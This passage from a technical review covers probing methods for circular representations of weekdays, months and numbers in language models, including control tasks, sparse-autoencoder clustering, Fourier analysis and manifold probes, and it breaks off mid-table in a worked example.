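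In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ran a leave-one-out test on six models' embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each word before its layers run. Their probe scores each candidate position in the list with a set of sine waves whose frequencies, amplitudes and phases it learns. In every model, it decoded 6 of 7 missing days and 11 of 12 missing months. An earlier sinusoidal probe, whose waves were less adjustable, decoded 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months.

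The errors were always on the first item, Monday or January. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, the errors moved to the new first item, Sunday or December, so they suspect that the probe fails at the value zero. That seems right, and a probe would be unlikely to get 11 of 12 months right if the embeddings were unordered. But the scores are each probe's best held-out accuracies, so they are somewhat inflated. The learned frequencies are also not tied to a period of 7 or 12, so the probe might score well on a gently bending curve whose ends don't meet. Its only errors are at the start of the list, which is where a circle would have to close. The result is therefore good evidence that the embeddings are ordered, but weaker evidence that they form a circle.

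### Shuffling the week

The other way to detect an over-flexible probe is to train it on a false target and see how well it does. Hewitt and Liang made this standard practice in 2019 with their control tasks, which assign random labels to words. Memorising random labels for many thousands of words takes a lot of capacity, so they could make their probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer, using fewer training examples or penalising large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, was then the most popular remedy, but it did not reliably help.

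This strategy fails for weekdays because there are only seven words to memorise. Penalising large weights does not help either if the days form a simplex, because by symmetry the penalty is the same for the true order and a false one. *Probing via Prompting* identified the underlying problem in 2022, which is that control tasks assume the activations cannot already encode a random labelling. That assumption fails for seven well-separated days, whose activations encode all 360 circular orders at once.

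Later controls fit the false labels more closely to the structure that a probe could exploit. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, needed a control for probes that predict numbers. It shuffled the targets at random, repeated this ten times and reported how much of the control's error the real probe removed:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

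Comparing the error with the average error for shuffled orderings suits a circular probe well. Suppose a probe reaches an R² of 0.90 on five components that the days fully span. For weekdays, the error is 0.10, compared with an average of 0.17 for shuffled weeks, a reduction of only 40%. For months, the same R² gives an error of 0.10, compared with a shuffled average of 0.55, a reduction of 82%.

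The shuffle has to give all seven prompts about a day the same new label. If a researcher shuffles the 49 labels prompt by prompt, the seven prompts about Monday receive a mixture of labels, and a probe with five weights reaches an R² of only about 5/48, or 0.10, on its training data. A probe on any model that keeps the days apart will easily score higher than that, whatever order the days are in.

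*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different problem. Its probes read internal states from successive positions in a chain of reasoning and predict which states will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a circular probe, the counterpart of the first control would assign each day a fixed but wrong angle.

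A related control keeps the same labels but replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should repeat each analysis on such a network, where probes can still score well.

There are only 360 orders, so a researcher can refit the probe to every one, leaving out a day each time, and see where the calendar order ranks. The calendar order will rank first by chance once in 360 times, so no such test on a single set of weekday means can give a p-value below 1/360, or about 0.003. Months have so many more possible orders that this limit doesn't matter in practice.

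David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, train no weights, so their method can't create a circle by fitting. They compute the average activation for each day, measure the distances between all 21 pairs and check whether pairs further apart in the cycle are also further apart in the activations. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If the days formed a simplex, all the distances would be equal and there would be no ranking to correlate.

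Weekdays, months and clock hours scored about 0.6 to 0.8 against their natural cycles in prompts that specified no order. Zodiac signs scored about 0.3, and musical notes scored below zero. David and Fomin suggest that a model orders notes along a line by pitch.

In their main experiment, they told models that the only valid order of the week was a scrambled one, then read the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma-31B, the distances between days correlated at 0.87 with the scrambled cycle and at −0.03 with the calendar. Of all 5,040 orderings, the scrambled one in the prompt fitted best. Llama 3.1 8B did not form a ring in the scrambled order, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar ring.

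A measuring method that produced calendar circles regardless of the data could not have given this result. The result also limits what a calendar circle means, because the order depends on which token is measured. Gemma-31B still had the days in calendar order at the token for the day itself, and the new order appeared only by the end of the sentence. The day means in the two large models effectively occupied about four dimensions, so the new ring was not a flat circle, which would occupy two.

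### Circles found without day labels

A probe can produce an order that isn't in the model because it is fitted to the labels. PCA doesn't use labels, and the researcher adds them only afterwards to colour the points. If the model treated the days as interchangeable, every circular order would be equally likely to appear in a given plane, and the chance of seeing calendar order would be 1 in 360. For months, it would be about 1 in 20 million.

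Engels and colleagues found calendar circles for both weekdays and months in the top two principal components of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, at many layers but not all. Checking several planes raises the chance of finding calendar order by luck, though not by enough to matter for months. Four components can be paired in six ways, so the chance that at least one pair shows calendar order by luck is at most 1 in 60 for weekdays and 1 in 3 million for months. A circle in the top two components is also direct evidence that the planes differ in variance, because PCA puts the planes with the most variance first.

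The prompts tilt this comparison a little. They differ only in the day or month and in the number to add, so the differences between days have few rivals for the top components. A circle that emerged from ordinary text would be more impressive, and this is what the clustering of sparse autoencoder features provides. The method has three steps:

1. **Group the directions.** For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues took the roughly 25,000 dictionary directions of an SAE for layer 7 and sorted them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. Mistral's dictionary had 65,536 directions, too many for that algorithm, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster.
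2. **Rebuild the activations.** For one cluster at a time, they ran activations through the SAE and kept only the contributions from that cluster. Activations that used none of its directions dropped out.
3. **Look at the shape.** They applied PCA to what remained and examined the result, either by eye or with numerical tests.

The method relies on an SAE spreading many directions round a circle and using only the nearest few for each point. Two directions are enough to span the plane, but rebuilding most points on the circle would then require both at once, and SAE training penalises every extra active direction. Neighbouring directions have similar angles, so the clustering step should group them. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes and recovered both almost exactly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature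 manifolds* (2025) reports the same behaviour on a toy circle, where spreading out more directions, each active less often, slightly reduced the SAE's loss.

In GPT-2, the method found days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order round a circle. In Mistral, it found days and months. Mistral's circles also contained words that nobody had tried to place there, with words for the weekend between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. A probe fitted to seven day names has no target for "weekend", so fitting is unlikely to explain where the weekend words lie.

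Researchers still make choices at the last step. Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 of Mistral's 2,700, and plotted the components that showed each circle most clearly. These were usually the second and third components. The first corresponded to something like intensity, which set the radius, so they describe the shape as closer to a cone than a circle. Searching hundreds of clusters makes it easier to find some striking shape by chance, but it does much less to explain why the weekday cluster has the days in order.

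### Two tests for features that do not split

Engels and colleagues also wanted a numerical test for whether a two-dimensional shape is a single feature or two simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it is either separable or a mixture. A separable feature consists of statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of places. A mixture consists of parts that are never active together, such as a one-hot code for dog breeds. Real data rarely match either definition exactly, so they measure how closely a feature fits each one.

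The separability index rotates the plane through 1,000 angles, calculates at each one how much information one coordinate gives about the other, and takes the lowest value:

S = min over rotations of I(a; b).

Independent coordinates give 0. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values whatever the rotation, so the index stays high.

The mixture index looks for a narrow band that contains as many points as possible:

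M = max over v and c of P(|v · f + c| < ε × the root-mean-square of v · f + c), with ε = 0.1.

Here f is a point in the plane, and v and c set the direction and position of the band. In a mixture, one coordinate is near zero when the other part is active, so a single band can contain much of the data. In their artificial examples, the best band contained 64 per cent of a mixture's points and 18 per cent of an irreducible feature's points.

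In principle, this test should separate a circle from a simplex, since Engels and colleagues give a one-hot code on a simplex as an example of a mixture. In six dimensions, a flat slice through a simplex can hold six of its seven corners, or 86 per cent of the data. To keep the calculation manageable, however, they applied both indices to two-dimensional projections onto up to four pairs of neighbouring components and averaged the scores. If seven tight, equally common clusters sit on a heptagon, the best band holds two of them, or 29 per cent. A simplex projected so that it looks like a heptagon gives the same 29 per cent. High scores indicate that the points fill a plane and cannot be split into lower-dimensional parts. Neither index uses the names of the days, so swapping Tuesday and Friday leaves the scores unchanged, and the evidence for calendar order comes from the colours on the plot.

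Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Three clusters drawn at random would all reach the top 28 about twice in 100,000 draws. But the researchers had already picked these three by eye because they looked like circles, so the ranking mainly confirms that the indices match what the researchers saw. The ranking is also somewhat sensitive to how the two indices are combined, since another method put days 8th and years 12th but dropped months to 105th.

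Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. They may have failed to understand other high-scoring clusters, the clustering may miss some features, most features may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many. They also point out that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no intervention on the model, and that relaxing the definitions so features can meet them to a degree may make the result subjective.

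### What sparse autoencoders do to a circle

Newer work casts doubt on the clustering step. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. PCA on the model's own activations again showed the days in a cycle. They then asked whether an SAE represents such a shape compactly, with about as many directions as the shape has dimensions. For a flat circle, the SAE would use the same two directions together to represent every day.

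None of the SAEs did this well. As Bhalla and colleagues added directions one at a time, the share of a shape they could rebuild kept growing well after the number of directions passed the shape's number of dimensions, then levelled off. Individual SAE features covered small patches, and on the weekday circle they tended to respond to particular days. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and compare it to how groups of neurons in a brain divide up a range of values. They describe the result as diluted because many of the patches overlapped.

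Engels and colleagues expected some tiling. Their method also relies on directions for the same concept pointing in similar ways, and Bhalla and colleagues dispute that they do. They took the three SAE features that best captured each of three concepts (days, colours and temperature) and tested which of five similarity measures would sort the nine features back into their groups. The angle between directions failed. Measures of which features are active together, or tend not to be, worked best. One reason the angle failed is that directions on well-separated patches of a curve, or directions that jointly span its plane, can be almost perpendicular.

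Nine features are a small test, and the failure does little to undermine the GPT-2 and Mistral circles, because a poor grouping signal would make the method miss circles or break them up but would not put the days in calendar order. The finding matters more for the shapes that weren't found, since it offers a concrete reason why Engels and colleagues found so few besides the circles. Bhalla and colleagues' own method, which groups features by their joint activity, recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. They still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

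Tiling also makes the days look like a simplex again. If an SAE has a separate feature for each day, its list of features looks exactly like a one-hot code for seven unordered categories, whether or not the underlying activations form a ring. To recover the ring, Bhalla and colleagues had to project the activations themselves onto the plane or volume spanned by a group of directions. Of the views they compared, this one reproduced the original shape most faithfully.

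## What happens when different probes read the same activations?

Numbers are better than weekdays for testing probes. Many models have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so a researcher can fit a probe to 950 numbers and test it on the other 50. A probe that has only memorised its labels will fail this test, which is hard to set up with just seven days. Numbers also have both a linear order, from small to large, and a cycle, because their last digits repeat every ten.

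Since 2024, researchers have fitted most families of probe to numbers and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they gave the probes different targets. The reasons for those conflicts apply equally to weekdays and months, but the specific cycles found in numbers don't, because they depend on decimal notation.

### A straight line that misses the number

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B on addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They fitted a scalar probe to the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the raw values span nine orders of magnitude. R² was very high at every layer. A non-linear network with 256 hidden units did no better, and they concluded that models encode numbers linearly, or nearly so.

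Yet Zhu and colleagues found that, at every layer, fewer than half of the linear probes' predictions came within 1 per cent of the true value. R² can still be high because the numbers cover such a wide range. The dataset contains equally many numbers of each length, so a probe that recovered only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. A probe with a typical error of 7 per cent would reach 0.9999, but only about one in nine of its predictions would come within 1 per cent of the true value. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the actual predictions did cluster by number of digits.

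The non-linear network could compute more than the linear probe, but both had to predict a single magnitude, so neither tested whether the activations also encoded the digits in some cyclic form. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the true encoding might be close to linear but not identical to it, which leaves that possibility open.

One of their interventions suggested that Mistral represents each digit separately. While the model was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced its activation at the "6" with one from a run on 9999. It answered 7212, which is the sum of 5978 and 1234. But Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, so this is less surprising than it would be in a model with a single token for 567.

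### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva first examined the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. Misreading a single digit would produce this pattern, whereas noise on a number line would produce answers close to the correct one.

They then ran the numbers up to 2,000 through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fitted a separate circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers, and tested the probes on the other 200. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated this with the numbers written in other bases. The accuracies below are averages over all layers from the third onwards.

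| Base | Digits needed for 2,000 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 1 or 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bases 9, 10 and 11 are the fairest to compare because they need the same number of digits. Base 2 scores low partly because it needs eleven digits, and eleven digits that are each right 85 per cent of the time are all right only about 17 per cent of the time.

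The last row shows the attempt to read the whole value from one circle. With 2,000 positions on a circle, each occupies 0.18 degrees, so an angular error of a tenth of a degree already gives the wrong number. A digit probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still round correctly. The failure at base 2,000 therefore shows that any such circle is imprecise, but one may still exist. Weekdays allow an even larger error, almost 26 degrees, so a circular probe can name every day correctly from a circle that is far too imprecise for arithmetic.

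Levy and Geva also compared edits made with the two kinds of probe. They asked Llama 3 8B for the value of x + 0 and, at layer 3, reflected one digit's position to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Edits along a linear probe's direction, scaled to reach a specific number, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

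Zhu and colleagues had reported far more success with a linear direction, but they counted any increase in the answer as a success. By that measure, pushing Mistral's activations along the direction in layers 14 to 19 worked 73 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible if the activations contain both a rough direction for magnitude and more precise circles for the digits.

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison by fitting four kinds of probe to the same activations: a scalar probe, a circular probe, logistic regression and a non-linear network. They had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers, and used each probe to predict the first digit of the model's answer from the activation at the equals sign. The scalar probe did badly at every layer, while the other three levelled off at about 92 per cent accuracy in the last few layers. When the sums appeared as steps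 in worked solutions to word problems, logistic regression and the network again reached about 92 per cent, but the circular probe reached only about 85 per cent.

The three-way tie suggests that one plane holds nearly everything the larger probes can extract about the digit. It is weaker evidence that the digits form a closed loop. Two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000 add up to at least 200, so the correct first digit runs only from 2 to 9, and these prompts barely test whether 9 lies next to 0. A circular probe would work almost as well if the digits formed an open horseshoe. Experiments with weekdays and months can test whether the loop closes, provided that they include every value.

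### Reading the whole number from many waves

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered a number's exact value from its input embedding, using a probe that combines waves of many periods. An ordinary classifier can't be tested on unseen numbers, because each model has only one embedding for a number such as 42. If that embedding is left out of the training set, the classifier never learns a weight vector for 42.

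Their sinusoidal probe avoids this problem by computing the weight vector from a formula. Each candidate number n has a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies. One learned map compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, another converts the list to 100 numbers, and the probe chooses the n for which the two results match best. Because the list for 42 is known in advance, the probe can recognise 42 without having been trained on its embedding.

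Kadlčík and colleagues compared this probe with three others: scalar regression on the value, scalar regression on its logarithm, and a version of their own design that used binary digits instead of waves. They split the numbers into 20 parts and tested each part with a probe fitted to the rest. In each test, the probe had to choose among all 1,000 numbers, not just the held-out ones.

The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate in nearly every model from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and was often close to perfect. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, it misread only the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers also fitted the probes to random vectors and to embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases, so the probes could not have produced the order themselves.

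A control result of zero is convincing with 1,000 numbers but would be much less so with seven days, since random guessing gets only one day right on average.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. It must represent the numbers precisely in some form that the waves don't capture. A researcher who had tested only this model might have concluded that number embeddings are imprecise, a mistake Kadlčík and colleagues think earlier work made about models in general. Similarly, a circular probe for weekdays could fail even if the model represents them precisely in another form.

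Štefánik and colleagues followed up with a probe that learns its own frequencies, but they left out models above 30 billion parameters, so the exception remains unexplained. To check whether the result holds beyond the embeddings, they fitted probes to every layer of six models, using recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical problems as prompts, and tested them on unseen numbers. Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in almost all layers other than the first and last.

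The prompts used to fit a probe also affected where it worked. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to ordinary text also worked on artificial sums, but probes fitted to artificial sums did not work well on ordinary text. Researchers usually fit weekday probes to a single template such as "Two days from Monday is", so a probe that scores perfectly on that template may well fail on a news story.

Štefánik and colleagues also showed that a general-purpose tool can underestimate how much of a long number a model retains. Models split long numbers into several tokens, and the study tested how much information about the earlier tokens remains at the last one. TunedLens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the model's final predictions, recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, and with only about 50 per cent accuracy. The sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding token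 99 per cent of the time.

### Fourier spikes without readable remainders

So far, the better-matched probe has found more. Fu and colleagues found the opposite problem, a periodic pattern that is plainly visible in the embeddings but useless to a linear probe. They made two measurements on the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. One was the Fourier spectrum, which breaks the sequence of embeddings into waves:

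F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, N is 1,000 and ν is the frequency. A spike at ν = 1/10 means that the embeddings contain an unusually strong pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The other measurement was the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts the remainder after dividing n by T. Fu and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that different values of T are comparable:

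κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing gives a κ of 0 and perfect classification gives 100 per cent.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined that was trained on ordinary text, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings. They even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, with no model involved.

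To compare architectures fairly, Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, and the LSTM, from 1997, are both recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. All four rows below have clear spikes at 2, 5 and 10.

| System | κ for remainder after 2 | κ for remainder after 10 |
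|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | About 0 | About 0 |

The transformer and Gated DeltaNet were trained with Muon, a newer algorithm than the one used for the LSTM. With the LSTM's algorithm, they still reached 72 and 70 for remainders after 10, so Muon doesn't explain the gap.

This happens because Fourier power at period ten and its harmonics depends only on class means, where a class is all the numbers with the same remainder after division by ten, such as 3, 13 and 23. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value at every member of a class, so the Fourier sum adds up each class. The between-class scatter, S_B, is the spread of the class means around the overall average, and the within-class scatter, S_W, is the spread of individual numbers around their own class mean. Fu and colleagues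 prove that the total power at period T and its harmonics, divided by N, equals the total between-class scatter, so those frequencies contain no information about S_W.

A linear probe needs both. How well it can separate the classes along a direction v depends on the ratio

(v · S_B v) / (v · S_W v),

which compares the spread of the means along v with the spread within each class. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Its means were well apart only in directions where the individual numbers varied even more.

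A calendar makes the construction in their proof easier to picture. Number the days of a 52-week year from 0 to 363, with Monday as day 0 of each week, and give each date a single coordinate:

e = (day of the week) + B × (week of the year)

If B is 0.01, the week adds at most 0.51, so the dates form seven separate groups and a linear classifier can identify the weekday of every date. If B is 10, the dates lie in calendar order along a line, and the sequence of weekdays repeats 52 times. A seven-way linear classifier can only divide the line into seven intervals, so it gets at most 58 of the 364 dates right, or 16 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Yet the power at period 7 and its harmonics is identical in both cases, because changing B moves all seven class means by the same amount.

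The other half of the theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance without any periodic power, is slightly too broad. It holds for logistic regression and for probes fitted by least squares, including circular probes, because with equal-sized classes these methods give non-zero weights only when the class means differ. But there may still be a linear cut that beats chance and that these methods would not find. For example, if one class has points at −1, −1 and 2 and the other has three points at 0, both means are 0, but a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six points correctly.

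Fu and colleagues leave open whether the same gap between spikes and probes arises for weekdays and months. It mostly can't arise in the embedding table. Each class of numbers contains 100 different embeddings, but "Monday" has only one, apart from variants such as a lower-case spelling, so there is hardly any within-class scatter to hide the signal. The gap becomes possible in later layers, where every prompt about Monday produces a different activation.

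### What makes remainders readable

Fu and colleagues traced the source of the spikes by altering the training text. They replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number appears overall, which destroyed any link between a number and its surroundings. The transformer's spikes remained, but κ fell to chance. Other changes to the text preserved more of these links and lowered κ less.

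| Training text | κ for remainder after 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Sequences of numbers moved to unrelated text | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | About 0 |

How often each number occurs is enough to produce spikes, but whether a probe can read remainders depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. Weekday names also differ in frequency, so some variation among their embeddings could be unrelated to the order of the week.

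Architecture also mattered. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer added its output to its input as transformer layers do, raised κ from chance to 85 for remainders after division by 2 and to 39 for remainders after division by 10. The within-class scatter also became less lopsided, with the ratio of its largest to smallest variance falling from 8,569 to 1,048.

Models trained only on addition learned remainders that probes could read, but for a different reason. With numbers of up to nine digits, each token holds three digits, so every token of the answer is a sum that wraps round at 1,000. Nothing wraps when the sums fit in a single token, and the probes then stayed near chance. Switching to base 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, instead of 2, 5 and 10, so we can infer little about a seven-day week from the periods found for numbers.

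Remainders after division by 7 are among the hardest for probes to read. All eight published models had a κ above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For 7, DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, scored 84, and the other seven scored below 6. These probes read numerals rather than day names, so a model could score poorly on this test and still arrange Monday to Sunday in a circle.

### Ten classes against two dimensions

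Fu and colleagues applied a ten-way classifier, which can use nine dimensions, and a circular probe, which uses two, to the models they had trained on addition. For the model trained on long numbers, the classifier's κ was nearly perfect, and the circular probe identified the last digit of 84 per cent of held-out numbers. For the model trained on short numbers, the circular probe's accuracy was 11 per cent, barely better than guessing.

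The two probes can disagree much more sharply than that. Suppose a model stores only whether a digit is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5. The ten digits then have ten different combinations, which form the corners of a pentagonal prism, and a linear classifier can separate them all. A circular probe with period 10 can do no better than predict the same point for every digit, because waves of period 2 and 5 are uncorrelated with a wave of period 10.

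The same could happen with months. Each month has its own pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so if a model stored only those two cycles, a classifier could identify all twelve months, but a circular probe would score an R² of zero. The week can't be split into shorter cycles this way because 7 is prime. Each of its three harmonics separates all seven days, but only the first puts them in calendar order.

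### Scoring several shapes at once

A researcher who fits only a circular probe will learn how well a circle fits, but not whether a line or a set of clusters would have fitted better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the choice into a contest. Each candidate shape becomes a rule for how far apart any two values should be. For weekdays, four of their rules would give these distances:

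| Candidate shape | Monday to Tuesday | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Circle, measured straight across | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| Circle, measured round the edge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unordered clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each rule, the method looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces the distances as closely as possible. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on held-out examples:

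S = Σ (‖W xᵢ − W xⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs of examples, x is an activation, and d is the distance the rule specifies. The shape with the lowest stress is the best fit.

The main calendar test used all 365 dates of the year, giving a cyclic concept almost as many values as in the number experiments. Each prompt described three people doing something on different dates and asked who did it first. At the end of the prompt, a circle fitted the activations best in instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the best fit was a circle with distances measured along its edge. Deciding who was first only requires the order of dates from January to December, which a line could represent, so the circle seems to reflect how the models represent dates in general rather than what the task required.

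When the prompt asked instead which person had acted in spring, separate clusters best fit the activations at the end of the prompt. The shape of a calendar concept therefore depends on the task as well as on the layer and token.

Tiblias and colleagues also checked that the method does not find whatever shape it looks for. When they assigned labels at random, stress was consistently high. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to the subspace the method had found for dates lowered the model's accuracy, but adding the same noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

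The best-scoring shape often won by a small margin. To separate the leading shapes, the researchers had to repeat ten-fold cross-validation five times and then resample the data 500 times. They suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once. This is plausible because W can pick out a line in some directions and a circle in others, so close scores may mean that both shapes are present.

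To apply the method to weekdays, the map would need six dimensions instead of three. Three dimensions can fit four equally distant seasons but not seven equally distant days, so a three-dimensional map would favor the circle over the cluster hypothesis. As with a circular probe, the held-out examples would also have to be whole days rather than new prompts about days the probe was trained on.

### Letting the probe choose its target

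Supervised multi-dimensional scaling can choose only among the shapes on its list. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the list. His Manifold Probe asks which functions of a concept are linearly readable and builds the shape from the answers. It does this with two regressions:

1. **Find a readable function.** Choose a function f of the concept's value z, together with weights w and a constant b, to minimise Σ (f(z) − w · x − b)² over all examples. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1; otherwise the probe could set everything to zero and make no errors.
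2. **Find its direction.** Choose a vector u and a constant vector c to minimise Σ ‖x − u f(z) − c‖². This gives the direction in which the activation moves as f changes.

The probe repeats both steps, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Adding the results gives a curve in activation space:

φ(z) = u₁ f₁(z) + u₂ f₂(z) + …

An ordinary probe does only half of the first regression, because the researcher has already chosen f. Choosing the day number as f gives scalar regression, and choosing the cosine and sine gives a circular probe. The readout weights w can also differ from the direction u, because w may have to cancel out unrelated information.

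Modell tried the method on the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. He fed each title and its creator to Llama 2 7B and fitted the probe to half of the activations at the last token. The most readable function was almost exactly the year itself, which agrees with earlier reports of a linear representation of time. The activations also contained other readable functions, which make the representation a curve, and regression on the year would have missed them. When he rotated the top five functions at layer 16 to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.44 on unseen works.

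Adding points from a three-dimensional version of the curve to the activations shifted the model's answers towards the chosen year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had vanished by layer 20. It also varied considerably with the target year.

Modell built f from splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, so that it could take many forms. He penalised functions that bend sharply. This suits years, which have a beginning and an end. The method also works with any other set of building blocks, and for weekdays the natural choice is the cosine and sine waves of the week's three harmonics.

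With the six waves, the probe could find the same patterns as with a sufficiently flexible spline, since both can reproduce any seven numbers that average zero. The difference comes from the penalty on bending. On an open interval from Monday to Sunday, the day number is a straight line, so it incurs no penalty. On a closed loop, it has to drop from 6 back to 0 between Sunday and Monday. The same penalty then weights the three harmonics in the ratio 1 : 16 : 81, and the day number's penalty is about 15 times that of a single slow wave of equal variance. A strong penalty could therefore bias the result towards a line on the open interval or a circle on the closed loop, whatever data the probe is fitted to.

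With a smaller penalty, the scores reflect the size of each harmonic relative to the noise. Suppose the calendar circle has a radius of 2, the second harmonic has a radius of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The best linear readouts then have an R² of 0.67 for the first harmonic and 0.33 for the second. The cosine and sine of each harmonic have the same score because a circle has no preferred starting day. If the days formed a simplex, all six cosine and sine functions would have the same score.

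This ranking relies on noise. If every prompt about Monday produced the same activation, and likewise for the other days, a probe could read all six functions perfectly and the scores would not depend on the shape. Modell also warns that the method needs many more examples than the activations have dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. For smaller datasets, such as the 49 weekday prompts that Engels and colleagues used, he suggests compressing the activations with PCA first, so the researcher must again choose how many components to keep.

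## Why do weekdays and months form circles?

In the models that researchers have examined, the calendar circle is usually larger than the week's other two circles, so PCA tends to show the days in order. If the models stored the days as a simplex, the calendar circle would be no larger than the others, and PCA would not favor calendar order. Karkada and colleagues trace the difference to ordinary text, where January appears close to February more often than close to July. A model that learns this pattern will arrange the months in a circle, even if it never has to work out a date.

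### From word counts to vectors

Word embeddings of the word2vec type learn only from which words appear near one another. Karkada and colleagues summarise that information in a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i, j) is how often the two words occur close together, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. Unrelated words have an entry of 0. In general, the entry is close to the logarithm of the ratio of P(i, j) to P(i)P(j), unless that ratio is very large or very small. For example, words that occur together twice as often as they would by chance have an entry of 0.67, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

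Training such an embedding roughly means finding vectors whose inner products match the table. In the simplest version of the theory, the match is exact if there are enough dimensions. The shape that the twelve month vectors form then depends only on the 12-by-12 block of the table that contains the entries for pairs of months.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that each entry in the block depends only on the interval between its two months. January–February, June–July and December–January all share one value, pairs two months apart share another, and so on. The block is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

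### A worked week

Suppose the entry for a day with itself is 1 and the value halves with each day of distance, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The first three rows are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
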